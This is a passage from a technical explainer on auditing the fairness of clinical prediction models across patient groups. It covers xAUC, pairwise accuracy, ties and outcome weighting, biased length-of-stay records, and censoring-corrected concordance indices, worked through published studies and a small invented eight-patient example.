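In *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility*, Cui, Pan and colleagues (2020) later applied the xAUC to predictions of whether a patient would spend more than a week in intensive care. They compared white patients with all others in two public databases, using 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 17,402 from eICU. For MIMIC-III, the models used measurements from the first 48 hours. They randomly split the data ten times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the gap over the ten tests.

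| Average gap between white and other patients | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.043 | 0.088 |
| Linear model trained to maximize the AUC | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| RankBoost | 0.025 | 0.083 |

The gap was at least twice as large in eICU as in MIMIC-III for every model. Cui and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women in predictions of long stays. They guess that ethnicity matters more than sex because it is more closely linked to patients' economic circumstances, but they did not test this.

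Cui and colleagues report only the absolute value of the gap, so a hospital that wants to act on these results cannot tell whether the models ranked white patients or other patients too low. They also tested whether the average gap differed from zero, but an average of absolute values is above zero even if the model is fair and the gap varies only by chance. The eICU gaps are three to five times their standard deviation across the ten splits, so the choice of split is unlikely to explain them. The evidence is weaker for RankBoost in MIMIC-III, where the gap is 2.5 times its standard deviation.

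The same study found gaps of 0.21 to 0.29 between men and women in the Framingham data, about four or five times the gap that Kallus and Zhou found. Both studies used data on 4,658 people and seven predictors. It is unclear why the results differ, but the difference suggests that we can learn little about one model by auditing another, even if they share the same data.

Pfohl and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute. A poster on the study by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah lists cohorts of 198,644 from Stanford's hospital records, 8,074,571 from the Optum database and 26,170 from MIMIC-III. The outcomes included death, readmission, a hospital stay of at least 7 days, and an intensive-care stay of more than 3 or 7 days. The researchers compared patients by sex, age group, and race and ethnicity.

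They mainly studied what happens when training penalizes differences between the groups' score distributions. Some of the penalties targeted separation. In theory, a model that fully satisfies separation has no xAUC gap, because it makes no difference which group either patient in a pair comes from. But the penalties nearly always made the models perform worse within groups, and their effect on cross-group ranking varied from one combination to another. A hospital therefore can't assume that training a model towards separation will fix its queue, and has to measure the trained model's xAUC.

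In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) studied a naturally yes-or-no outcome. Hospital staff in Ontario formally record a delay when a patient no longer needs acute care but cannot safely leave. The researchers predicted whether this would happen within 90 days, using 8.9 million admissions of people aged 65 and over between 2004 and 2022. About 9% of the admissions led to a delay. Their best model had an AUC of 0.822 on a held-out tenth of the data.

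They compared women with men, rural with urban residents, and people from areas with high residential instability with everyone else. They divided one xAUC by the other instead of subtracting, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. The ratios were roughly between 0.9 and 1.1, within their tolerance of 20% in either direction, so they concluded that the model ranked patients fairly across groups.

That tolerance is wide. If the two xAUCs average 0.82, a ratio of 0.9 means they are about 0.78 and 0.86. The gap, 0.09 before rounding, is as large as the one in eICU that Cui and colleagues described as an obvious disparity. A ratio of 0.8 means xAUCs of about 0.73 and 0.91, a gap of 0.18, close to the gap in the COMPAS data. The study also gives no confidence intervals, but with so many patients the sampling error is probably small.

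Ghazalbash and colleagues then recalibrated the model separately for each group. This preserves the order of patients within a group but can move one group's scores relative to another's. The within-group AUCs hardly changed, while the xAUC ratio rose from about 0.9 to about 1.1 in some cases. They call this a minor fluctuation because both values are within the tolerance, but a ratio that crosses 1 means the advantage has switched from one group to the other.

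### What a yes-or-no outcome discards

Delayed discharge is already a yes-or-no outcome, so the xAUC loses no information about it. Length of stay must be split at a cut-off, and the xAUC gap depends on that cut-off, as did the gap in the share of long stays that the model flags. Cui and colleagues used a cut-off of a week in 2020 and three days in 2023, when they analysed a larger set of eICU data. The table shows the effect of the cut-off for the eight patients.

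| A long stay is at least | xAUC(A, B) | xAUC(B, A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 days | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 7 days | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 days | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 10 days | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |

Moving the cut-off from 7 days to 8 doubles the gap. A3, who stayed 7 days with a prediction of 9, then counts as a short-stay patient and outranks both long-stay patients in group B. At a cut-off of 3 days, xAUC(A, B) is undefined because nobody in group B had a short stay.

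The xAUC also does not account for how long the long stays were. With a cut-off of 7 days, a stay of 8 days counts the same as one of 60. Suppose B4 had stayed 60 days instead of 10, still with a prediction of 8. The model ranks B4 below A3, so if the social worker had only two places, A4 and A3 would get them. Yet every xAUC in the example would stay the same, because the xAUC does not compare patients who both had long stays, such as A3 and B4.

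The xAUC gives every mistake the same weight among the pairs it compares. Ranking a patient who stayed 6 days above one who stayed 7 counts as much as ranking a patient who stayed 1 day above one who stayed 60. Grades of severity also lose information. To calculate an xAUC for mild, moderate and severe cases, an analyst must merge two of the grades, and the result doesn't measure whether the model can tell those two apart.

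## Pairwise accuracy: ranking patients by length of stay or grade of severity

To use all the information in a length of stay, an analyst can compare every two patients whose stays differ, not just those on opposite sides of a cut-off. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, built a family of fairness measures on these pairs. The basic quantity is the pairwise accuracy,

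A(a over b) = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Yᵢ > Yⱼ, i in a, j in b),

which is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly when the patient with the longer stay is in group a and the other is in group b. With a yes-or-no outcome, it is the same as xAUC(a, b).

The idea comes from recommendation systems. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen et al., 2019) examines whether a system ranks items from one group too low, such as posts by one demographic group on a social network. It measures how often an item the user clicked ranked above a relevant item the user did not click.

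Beutel and colleagues use an example with three items from each of two groups, A and B, to show why one overall accuracy figure isn't enough. In one case the system ranks the items A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In the other it ranks them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. Both times the clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from the other group, while B1 ranks above none. Beutel and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for pairs within a group and pairs between groups. Narasimhan and colleagues extended the method to continuous outcomes and to any number of groups.

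### The matrix of pairwise accuracies

With k groups, the pairwise accuracies form a k × k matrix. The eight patients give the following one.

| | Shorter stay in A | Shorter stay in B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer stay in A | 6 of 6 correct | 7 of 7 correct |
| Longer stay in B | 3 of 9 correct | 6 of 6 correct |

When a patient in group B stayed longer than a patient in group A, the model usually predicted the longer stay for the patient in A. The directional gap was 1.00 − 0.33 = 0.67. With a cut-off of 7 days, the xAUC gap was only 0.25, because this cut-off excluded five of the six misordered pairs.

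Narasimhan and colleagues define several standards of fairness based on the matrix:

- Cross-group equal opportunity requires A(a over b) to be the same for every two different groups, in both directions. The model fails, with 1.00 and 0.33.
- Within-group equal accuracy requires A(a over a) to be the same for every group. The model passes, with 1.00 in both.
- Pairwise equal opportunity requires every entry in the matrix to be the same, so the model fails.
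- Marginal equal opportunity requires equal row averages. A group's row average is the accuracy over all pairs in which its member had the longer stay, whichever group the other patient is in. It is 13/13 in group A and 9/15, or 0.60, in group B.
- A group's column average covers the pairs in which its member had the shorter stay. It is 0.60 in group A and 1.00 in group B.
- Symmetric equal accuracy requires the sum of the row and column averages to be the same for every group. The model passes, with 1.60 in both.
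- Pairwise statistical parity ignores the actual stays. It requires a patient from one group to score above a patient from another half the time. Patients in A have the longer prediction in 13 of the 16 cross-group pairs, so the model fails.

The symmetric measure does not detect the problem because each misordered pair counts once against each group. For example, when the model wrongly puts A3 above B3, it lowers the row average of group B and the column average of group A.

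An auditor can relax the standards by allowing a small difference between the entries, such as 0.1, or by looking only at the lowest entry.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Cross-group equal opportunity suits a single queue in which a high place is a benefit, such as the social worker's list. Wang and colleagues contrast it with within-group accuracy, using the example of two patients in an emergency room. Under within-group accuracy, the model should be about as likely to order two patients from the same group correctly whichever group that is. Under cross-group equal opportunity, its accuracy in ordering two patients from different groups should not depend on which group the more urgent patient comes from.

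Within-group equal accuracy is enough if patients from different groups never compete, for instance because men and women have beds on separate wards. It can also be safer if outcomes are hard to compare across groups. Narasimhan and colleagues imagine jazz lovers who give all jazz recordings four or five stars and classical critics who rarely give five, so a four-star jazz recording isn't necessarily better than a three-star classical one. Similarly, if insurance affects when patients are discharged, we learn more about their health by comparing two patients with the same insurance than two with different insurance.

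Row averages are useful when a group is too small for reliable figures in every cell, but they can hide low accuracy in a single cell. In an illustration by Narasimhan and colleagues, a model ranks a cheap French restaurant above an expensive restaurant in 70% of pairs, but in only 56% when the expensive restaurant is Chinese.

Symmetric accuracy suits predictions that nobody competes over, such as an estimate that helps families prepare for a patient's return, though errors measured in days would usually be more informative. Statistical parity might appeal to a hospital that doesn't trust its recorded stays at all, but it ignores real differences in illness. In the example, even a perfect model would fall slightly short of parity, because patients in A had the longer stay in only 7 of the 16 cross-group pairs.

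An auditor can test for age bias without dividing age into bands, by comparing the model's accuracy on pairs in which the older patient stayed longer with its accuracy on pairs in which the younger patient did. Narasimhan and colleagues made the same comparison for predicted crime rates in 1,994 US communities, using the percentage of Black residents in place of age, and found a gap of 0.33.

None of the datasets is clinical, but the results show that a model trained only to minimize squared error can have a large gap. When such a model predicted the undergraduate grades of 27,234 law students, the directional gap between men and women was 0.30. Adding a constraint during training cut it to 0.02.

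### Ties and grades

Like Therneau and Atkinson, Narasimhan and colleagues leave out pairs of patients with the same outcome. Survival studies often do the same. For example, *Robust Selection of Cancer Survival Signatures from High-Throughput Genomic Data* excludes pairs of patients who had the event at the same time.

Ties are common when hospitals count stays in whole days. In *Racial Disparities in Length of Stay Among Severely Ill Patients*, Chesley, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied 84,685 US patients with sepsis, three quarters of whom stayed 6.7 days or less. If the hospitals had recorded only completed days, the patients in that three quarters would have shared seven values, from 0 to 6, and at least 8% of all pairs of patients in the study would have been tied.

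Grades of severity produce many more ties, but they still contain more information than a yes-or-no outcome. *Beyond Sarcopenia*, a study of recovery from COVID-19, graded patients' everyday functioning on a five-level scale. It used a version of the concordance index that works with all five levels and equals the AUC when there are only two.

Suppose the hospital had recorded the eight stays only as short (under 5 days), medium (5 to 9 days) or long (10 days or more). Seven of the 28 pairs would be tied and left out. A(A over B) would be 4 of 4 and A(B over A) would be 3 of 7, so the gap would shrink from 0.67 to 0.57, although the predictions are the same. Two of the model's six mistakes would disappear because B1 and A1 both had short stays, and B3 and A3 both had medium ones. Patients with similar outcomes are the hardest to put in order, so leaving out ties usually makes a model look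 better.

Tied scores are a separate problem, because the patients have a correct order that the model doesn't provide. The definition by Narasimhan and colleagues uses a strict inequality, so a tied score counts as an error. Other analysts give it half credit or leave the pair out. The table shows what happens if the model, too, predicts only short, medium or long stays.

| Treatment of tied scores | A(A over B) | A(B over A) | Gap | Within A | Within B |
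|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Half credit | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Left out | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap in the top row is more than twice the gap in the bottom row. Counting ties as errors also makes the model look worse within group B than within group A, although the model never puts two members of the same group in the wrong order.

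Giving tied pairs half credit, which treats a tie as a coin toss, is usually the best choice. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses half credit to test whether AI reviewers make more comments on weaker research papers, where ties arise because comment counts, like lengths of stay in days, are whole numbers. But if a hospital gives places to tied patients in order of arrival, the auditor should apply that rule to the pairs instead. Staff might then favour one group in a way that the model's scores would not show.

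### Weighting pairs by the difference in outcome

Like the xAUC, pairwise accuracy gives every misordered pair the same weight. A social worker would hardly notice if the model misordered two patients whose stays differed by a day, but misordering two whose stays differed by 30 days could leave someone without help for a month.

Narasimhan and colleagues suggest weighting pairs by the difference between their outcomes. One simple version counts each pair in proportion to the difference in days:

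A_w(a over b) = Σ (Yᵢ − Yⱼ) × 1[Sᵢ > Sⱼ] / Σ (Yᵢ − Yⱼ),

where both sums run over pairs in which i is in group a, j is in group b and i stayed longer. The term 1[Sᵢ > Sⱼ] is 1 if the model orders the pair correctly and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the differences in stay across the nine pairs in which the patient in B stayed longer add up to 33 days. The three pairs that the model orders correctly account for 20 of those days, so the weighted accuracy is 20/33, or 0.61, instead of 0.33. The weighted accuracy in the other direction is still 1, so the gap falls from 0.67 to 0.39. The model still favours group A, but most of its mistakes involve patients whose stays were only a few days apart.

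This weighting is also equivalent to combining the xAUCs for every cut-off in whole days. Two patients who stayed 4 and 8 days fall on opposite sides of four cut-offs (5, 6, 7 and 8 days), so the pair counts four times. Across all the cut-offs, xAUC(B, A) covers 33 pairs, of which 20 are in the right order, the same figures as above.

But a few long stays can again determine the result. If B4 had stayed 60 days instead of 10, pairs with B4 would make up 93% of the weight in A_w(B over A). An auditor could limit this by capping each pair's weight at, say, a week. The auditor could also leave out pairs whose stays differ by less than two days, which makes A(B over A) 3 of 6 and A(A over B) 6 of 6. Either method adds a threshold, so it's sensible to report the unweighted figure as well.

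### Does a longer stay mean a sicker patient?

All these measures are valid only if the recorded outcomes rank patients in the right order. For planning beds they do, because a patient occupies a bed whatever the reason for the stay. But if a hospital uses predicted length of stay as a guide to how ill patients are, anything other than illness that shortens or lengthens a stay adds error to the outcome. If it affects one group more than another, it also biases the fairness measure.

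The sickest patients may have the shortest stays because they die. In *Neonatal tetanus in undocumented migrant families in Saudi Arabia*, babies who arrived in septic shock had shorter recorded stays, probably because they died sooner. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* (Brock, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) compares ways of dealing with deaths, using simulations and data on 1,635 older patients with pneumonia. Some researchers leave out the patients who died, and others count them as having the longest possible stay. These approaches lead to different estimates of how soon patients go home.

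Brock and colleagues object to leaving out patients who die, because nobody can tell at admission who will die. They recommend treating death as a competing risk, which means jointly estimating the chances of discharge and death by each day.

The choice affects pairwise accuracy too. Suppose A1's two-day stay ended in death.

| Treatment of A1 | A(A over B) | A(B over A) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
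| Keep the recorded stay | 7 of 7 | 3 of 9 | 0.67 |
| Leave A1 out | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Give A1 the longest stay | 9 of 11 | 1 of 5 | 0.62 |

If the auditor keeps the recorded stay, the model's ranking of A1 below B3 and B4 counts as correct, although A1 was the only one of the three who died.

Death rates can differ considerably between groups. In a study by Chesley and colleagues, 13.7% of Black patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 18.1% of white patients. Among patients with acute respiratory failure, the figures were 11.9% and 22.1%.

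Black patients also stayed longer, even when the researchers matched them with white patients who were similar in age, severity of illness, type of insurance and other respects, including whether they died in hospital. After matching, Black patients' stays were on average 1.26 days longer for sepsis (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.84) and 0.97 days longer for respiratory failure (0.05 to 1.89).

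Chesley and colleagues then estimated the difference among patients who would have survived whichever group they belonged to. The median stay for sepsis was 0.46 days longer for Black patients, and there was no significant difference for respiratory failure. Medians and averages aren't directly comparable, but these results suggest that the size of the gap depends partly on how researchers handle deaths.

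In another check, they replaced the recorded stays of patients who died with a long stay, and the gaps between Black and white patients hardly changed. However, they set this long stay at the 95th percentile of each group's own stays, so any existing difference between the groups carried over to the patients who had died. This makes the check less convincing.

### Waiting for care, insurance and language

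Many patients stay in hospital after they are well enough to leave. In Canada, they accounted for 17% of all acute-care bed days in 2022–2023, according to Ghazalbash and colleagues. *Burden of delayed discharge on acute hospital medical wards* found an average delay of 6.7 days among patients in Rome who were difficult to discharge. The severity of their illness did not explain the delay, which the study attributes to a lack of intermediate-care places and home care.

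A patient's income and insurance can affect the wait. Prusynski, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Skilled Nursing Facility Network Capacity and Hospital Length of Stay*, analysed 3.34 million hospital stays by patients who went on to a nursing facility. All were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Those who also had Medicaid stayed 7.4 days on average, and the others stayed 6.7. This comparison does not adjust for illness.

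But Prusynski and colleagues also cite earlier research in which patients with both kinds of insurance were 2.5 times as likely as commercially insured patients to have an avoidable delay. In their own data, stays were 3.5% shorter when nearby nursing facilities provided an extra hour of nursing per patient per day. A patient's length of stay can therefore depend on staffing at another institution.

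Payment may be part of the reason. *Exploring the Ramifications of Delayed Hospital Discharges* notes that Medicaid pays low rates in California, which makes its patients less attractive to nursing facilities. *Patient Factors Associated With Prolonged Length of Stay After Traumatic Brain Injury* found that long stays were linked to Medicaid but not to Medicare or commercial insurance, and suggests that delays in arranging coverage may contribute. *Predictors of Prolonged Hospital Length of Stay in Patients With Odontogenic Infections in Ghana* reports that some patients at one hospital stay on the ward after doctors discharge them, until they pay their bills.

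The evidence linking language to length of stay is mixed. *Associations Between Patients' Primary Spoken Language and Perioperative Outcomes After Hip Fracture* compared English speakers in the US with patients who mainly spoke another language. Those who mainly spoke another language stayed 0.95 days more if surgeons repaired the bone but 1.04 days less if they replaced the joint. In *Influence of Language Barriers on Postoperative Recovery After Hepatobiliary and Pancreatic Surgery*, patients with a language barrier stayed 14.4 days and others 12.8, but only 57 patients had a barrier and the difference was not statistically significant.

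Interpreters may affect length of stay. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes an Australian study in which stays were 59% shorter when patients had an interpreter only in the emergency department, and more than twice as long when they had one only on the ward. Patients who stay longer have more opportunities to see an interpreter on the ward, so the second result doesn't show that interpreters prolong stays.

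The direction of these differences also varies between places and diseases. Crooks, West and colleagues (2025), in *Improving patient flow*, studied 7,929 admissions of patients with COVID-19 to a hospital in Nottingham, where a senior member of staff recorded each day whether patients were medically safe to leave. After being recorded as safe to leave, Indian and Pakistani patients left 1.58 days sooner than white patients (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 2.86), and patients from richer areas waited longer than those from poorer ones. The researchers suggest that Indian and Pakistani patients may more often have family nearby to support them.

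In the US, *Age, Sex, and Race/Ethnicity in Clinical Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With COVID-19* found that Black patients' stays were 6% shorter than white patients' and Hispanic patients' were 14% longer. An auditor therefore can't correct the recorded stays by subtracting a standard number of days for each group.

A difference in average stays isn't proof of bias in the record either. In *Racial Disparities in Transcatheter Edge-to-Edge Repair Versus Open Mitral Valve Surgery*, a study of heart valve procedures, Black patients stayed about 7.8 days and white patients 5.6, a difference of roughly 40%. Adjusting for other factors reduced the difference to 6%.

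Using staff's grades of severity instead would not necessarily solve the problem. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* found that Black and Hispanic patients and those with limited English were less likely to receive a priority assessment at one US hospital. If staff underestimate how urgent some patients are, a model that reproduces their decisions will also underestimate it.

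### Passing a rank test against a biased record

The best-known example of this problem is a commercial US algorithm that predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems used it to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

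Costs may understate the needs of other groups too. *The Impact of Limited English Proficiency on Healthcare Access and Outcomes* (Twersky, Jefferson and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which Hispanic people with limited English spent $1,463 less on medical care than Hispanic people who spoke it well. Most of the studies in the review found that people with limited English had less access to care, so the lower spending probably doesn't mean they were healthier.

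A rank test against actual costs could have missed the bias, and a rank test against actual length of stay can miss bias in the same way. Suppose each patient in group B spent the last two days waiting for a place in a care home, while patients in group A left as soon as they were well enough. Then the patients in B needed 1, 3, 6 and 8 days of treatment, and those in A needed 2, 4, 7 and 12.

A model that predicted all eight recorded stays exactly would have a pairwise accuracy of 1 in every cell. If its predictions were compared with days of treatment needed instead, it would correctly order all six cross-group pairs in which the patient in B needed longer treatment, but only 7 of the 10 in which the patient in A did. If the hospital used the predictions to decide who should see a specialist first, some patients in A would wait behind patients in B who were less ill.

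A biased record can also exaggerate a gap. For the original model, A(B over A) is 3 of 9 when judged by recorded stays but 3 of 6 when judged by days of treatment. A(A over B) is 1 either way, so the gap falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

Beutel and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, because users can click only on items the system shows them and are more likely to click on those near the top. They solved it by showing two randomly chosen items in second and third place, in random order, for a small share of requests and recording which one the user clicked.

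A hospital can't randomize how long patients wait, but it can record when each patient is well enough to leave, as the Nottingham hospital did, and use the time until then as the outcome. This is an imperfect measure of illness because clinicians don't all apply the same standard, as Crooks and colleagues point out. It would also be the wrong outcome for the social worker, whose early planning is meant to shorten the wait for care after treatment ends.

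## Survival times, censoring and the concordance index within each group

To calculate pairwise accuracy, an auditor must know which patient in each pair had the longer outcome. A hospital knows how long its past patients stayed, but a survival study usually ends while some patients are still alive. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who joins a five-year study at the start and is alive at the end. The researchers know that this patient lived at least five years, but they cannot tell whether death came a day or 20 years after the study ended.

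Such a patient is *censored*, as is one who moves away or withdraws before the study ends. Leaving censored patients out would bias the results, because people who live longer are more likely to outlast the study. The C-index instead uses what the researchers know about them.

### Which pairs stay comparable

Survival data contain an observed time and an event indicator for each patient. Let Tᵢ be the time until patient i has the event and Uᵢ the time until follow-up ends. The observed time is Oᵢ = min(Tᵢ, Uᵢ). The event indicator δᵢ is 1 if the researchers saw the event and 0 if the patient is censored.

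Two patients are comparable if the one with the shorter observed time had the event. With death as the event, there are four cases:

- Both patients died, at different times. They are comparable.
- One died in month 4 and the other is censored at month 6. They are comparable, because the second patient outlived the first.
- One is censored at month 6 and the other died in month 7. They are not comparable, because the first may have died before or after the second.
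- Both are censored. They are not comparable.

The usual C-index is Harrell's C, which Frank Harrell and colleagues introduced in 1982. If S is a risk score, so that a higher score means an earlier expected death, then

C = Σ δᵢ × 1[Oᵢ < Oⱼ] × 1[Sᵢ > Sⱼ] / Σ δᵢ × 1[Oᵢ < Oⱼ],

where the sums run over all ordered pairs of patients. The denominator counts the comparable pairs and the numerator counts the concordant ones. If a model predicts survival time instead of risk, the patient who dies first should have the shorter prediction.

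### Losing sight of one patient

Suppose the actual and predicted figures for the eight patients are months of survival instead of days in hospital. If a clinic treats the patients with the shortest predicted survival first, the model now puts group A at a disadvantage, because it predicts that group A's patients will live longer than they do. The model predicted the correct order in only 3 of the 9 pairs in which a patient in A died before a patient in B.

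Now suppose B3 moved away in month 6, before dying in month 8, so the data show only that B3 lived at least six months. B3 can still be compared with A1, B1, A2 and B2, who all died before month 6, but no longer with A3, B4 and A4, who died later.

| Died first | Lived longer | All deaths observed | B3 censored at month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in A | Patient in B | 3 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| Patient in B | Patient in A | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
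| Patient in A | Patient in A | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Patient in B | Patient in B | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Anyone | Anyone | 22 of 28 | 20 of 25 |

The figure in the top row rises from 0.33 to 0.38 because the pair A3 and B3, which the model put in the wrong order, no longer counts. The directional gap falls from 0.67 to 0.63, although the model and the patients' true survival times haven't changed.

### Why the plain figure is biased

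Censoring removes some kinds of pair more often than others, so the losses do not average out even in a large study. If the first death in a pair happens at time t, the pair is comparable only if both patients are still under observation at t. Let K(t) be the probability that a patient's follow-up lasts beyond t. If patients leave independently of one another, both remain with probability K(t)². For example, if half the patients have left by the third year, three quarters of the pairs with a first death then are missing.

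As a study grows, Harrell's C therefore approaches

P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, Tᵢ < min(Uᵢ, Uⱼ)),

when the auditor wants P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ). The extra condition makes the result depend on how long the study happened to follow its patients, as Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures*, point out. The software guide scikit-survival's *evaluating survival models* warns that Harrell's C becomes too optimistic as censoring increases. This is what we would expect if a model predicts early deaths better than late ones.

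The bias can create a gap between groups that the model ranks equally well. Suppose that, in both groups, the first death comes within two years in half of all pairs. The model correctly orders 80% of these pairs and 60% of the rest, so the true C-index is 0.70 in each group. The study follows everyone in group A until death, but half of the patients still alive in group B drop out at two years. Only a quarter of the later pairs in B remain comparable, so Harrell's C there is (0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60) / 1.25 = 0.76. An auditor would report that the model ranks group B better by 0.06.

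Subtracting one group's concordance index from the other's doesn't remove the bias, because the bias differs between the groups. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) explains that the same problem arises when researchers compare two models on the same patients. The size of the bias depends on how each model ranks the patients, so the two biases generally don't cancel.

### Uno's correction

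Uno and colleagues correct the bias with inverse probability of censoring weighting, which gives more weight to observed pairs that were more likely to be lost to censoring. A pair whose first death is at time t gets a weight of 1/K(t)², where K(t) is the probability of remaining uncensored up to time t. If only a quarter of such pairs remain, each one counts four times.

*A Statistical Learning Take on the Concordance Index for Survival Analysis* (2023) gives a short derivation. Take two patients at random and consider the average value of

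δ₁ × 1[O₁ < O₂] / K(O₁)².

The numerator is 1 if patient 1 died before patient 2 and both were still under observation at that death, and 0 otherwise. If censoring is unrelated to survival, then among pairs in which patient 1 died first at time T₁, both patients were still under observation in a share K(T₁)². Dividing by K(T₁)² cancels this share, so the fraction averages P(T₁ < T₂), as it would without censoring. Adding the condition S₁ > S₂ and repeating these steps gives the probability that patient 1 died first and had the higher risk score. Dividing this probability by P(T₁ < T₂) gives the C-index the auditor wants.

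In the invented study, the later pairs in group B get a weight of 4, and the C-index returns to (0.80 + 4 × 0.25 × 0.60) / 2 = 0.70.

In practice, the analyst must estimate K from the data, usually with the Kaplan–Meier method. The estimate starts at 1, and each time follow-up ends for a patient who is still alive, the analyst multiplies it by the share of patients under observation who remain. In the example, A3, A4, B3 and B4 are under observation just before month 6 and three of them remain after it, so the estimate falls to 3/4. Pairs with a first death after month 6 then get a weight of 1/(3/4)², or 1.78. Of the eight comparable pairs in which a patient in A died first, only the pair A3 and B4 gets this weight, so the share of correct orderings becomes 3 / (7 + 1.78) = 0.34, close to the 0.33 that the auditor would have found without censoring.

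*Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) tested the correction in simulations, using a variant of the C-index. In one setting, with 70% of patients censored, the bias was 1.56% without weights and 0.31% with them. The unweighted bias was small, but it can still matter because audits are used to look for small differences.

### Separate weights for each group

Uno's weights use one curve for all patients, so they assume that follow-up is equally likely to end early in every group. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption in their cross-group version of the C-index. If the patient who dies first is in group a and the other is in group b, the weight is

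w(t) = 1 / (Kₐ(t) × K_b(t)),

where Kₐ(t) is the probability that a patient in group a remains uncensored beyond time t. The analyst estimates a separate Kaplan–Meier curve for each group. For pairs within one group, the weight is 1/Kₐ(t)².

In the example, nobody in group A is censored, so K_A stays at 1. In group B, censoring at month 6 reduces the number of patients under observation from two to one, so K_B falls to 1/2. The pair of A3 and B4 therefore has a weight of 2, counting once for itself and once for the missing pair of A3 and B3. The share of correct orderings is 3 / (7 + 2) = 0.33, the same as without censoring. The two shares match exactly only because the model misorders both pairs. In a real study, the remaining pairs have to resemble the missing ones on average for the weighting to correct for censoring.

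This resemblance depends on why patients leave. Wang and colleagues assume that within each group, censoring is unrelated to both survival time and score. This assumption would fail if patients in group B tended to move in with relatives in another city when their health got worse. The patients who remained would be healthier than those who left, and giving them more weight would not correct the difference.

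It would also fail if older patients were more likely to leave and the score depended on age. However, there is some evidence that the correction can tolerate this. *Optimal Sparse Survival Trees* (2024) reports that Uno and colleagues, in a later version of their work, described their C-index as "quite robust" when censoring depended on patients' characteristics.

Other methods explicitly allow censoring to depend on patients' characteristics. Gerds, Kattan and colleagues, in *Estimating a time-dependent concordance index for survival prediction models*, calculate the weights from a model that predicts censoring from these characteristics. Group-specific weights are a simple case where group is the only characteristic. This approach requires a correct censoring model. Breum and Martinussen (2024), in *Efficient nonparametric estimators of discrimination measures with censored survival data*,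 developed a correction that does not rely on choosing the right censoring model in advance and can use machine learning to estimate how censoring and survival depend on patients' characteristics.

Even their method assumes that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who leave the study would have lived as long as those who stay. Researchers can't check this from the study's data because they don't know when the patients who left died.

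### A cut-off time to keep the weights stable

Late in a study, few patients are still under observation and the weights become very large. If K(t) is 0.1, each pair counts 100 times, so a few patients can decide the result. Uno and colleagues therefore count only pairs in which the first death comes before a cut-off time τ. Wang and colleagues do the same and also require that patients in both groups have a real chance of remaining under observation until τ.

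Uno and colleagues show the effect with data on 3,087 people in the Framingham study, most of whom had between 10 and 13 years of follow-up. With cut-offs of 8, 10 and 12 years, the weighted C-index was close to Harrell's C, which was 0.75. With a cut-off of 14 years, the standard error of the weighted C-index was markedly larger. In a study of 295 patients with breast cancer, the confidence interval also widened when the cut-off was 15 years, when only 19 patients were still under observation.

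The wider intervals around the weighted C-index represent the uncertainty better than the narrow ones around Harrell's C, which do not account for the missing late pairs. In simulations based on the breast cancer data, the 95% confidence intervals for the weighted C-index contained the true value about 97% of the time with 300 patients and about 95% with 500.

The cut-off also changes what the C-index measures. With a cut-off of six months, the eight patients form 7 pairs in which the patient in A died first, 3 of them correctly ordered, and 5 in which the patient in B died first, all correctly ordered. Even with no censoring, the directional gap is then 0.57, compared with 0.67 for the whole period. This cut-off discards less information than dividing patients into long and short survivors, because two patients who died in months 2 and 3 still form a pair. An auditor should use the same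 cut-off for every group, and the group with the shortest follow-up limits how late that cut-off can be.

### Comparing the C-index within each group

The most common way to audit a survival model with the C-index is to calculate it within each group and compare the results. For groups A and B, the gap is |C(A) − C(B)|, where C(A) uses only pairs in which both patients are in A.

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, calculated the concordance index (C-index) separately for Black and white patients. Their Cox model predicts how long patients with advanced lung cancer will survive on immunotherapy, using nine inputs such as smoking status, blood test results and whether the cancer has spread to the liver. They trained it on patients from five centres in Europe and Israel, then tested it on 251 patients in Chicago. The C-index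 in Chicago was 0.65 overall (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.70), 0.68 among Black patients and 0.63 among white patients. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

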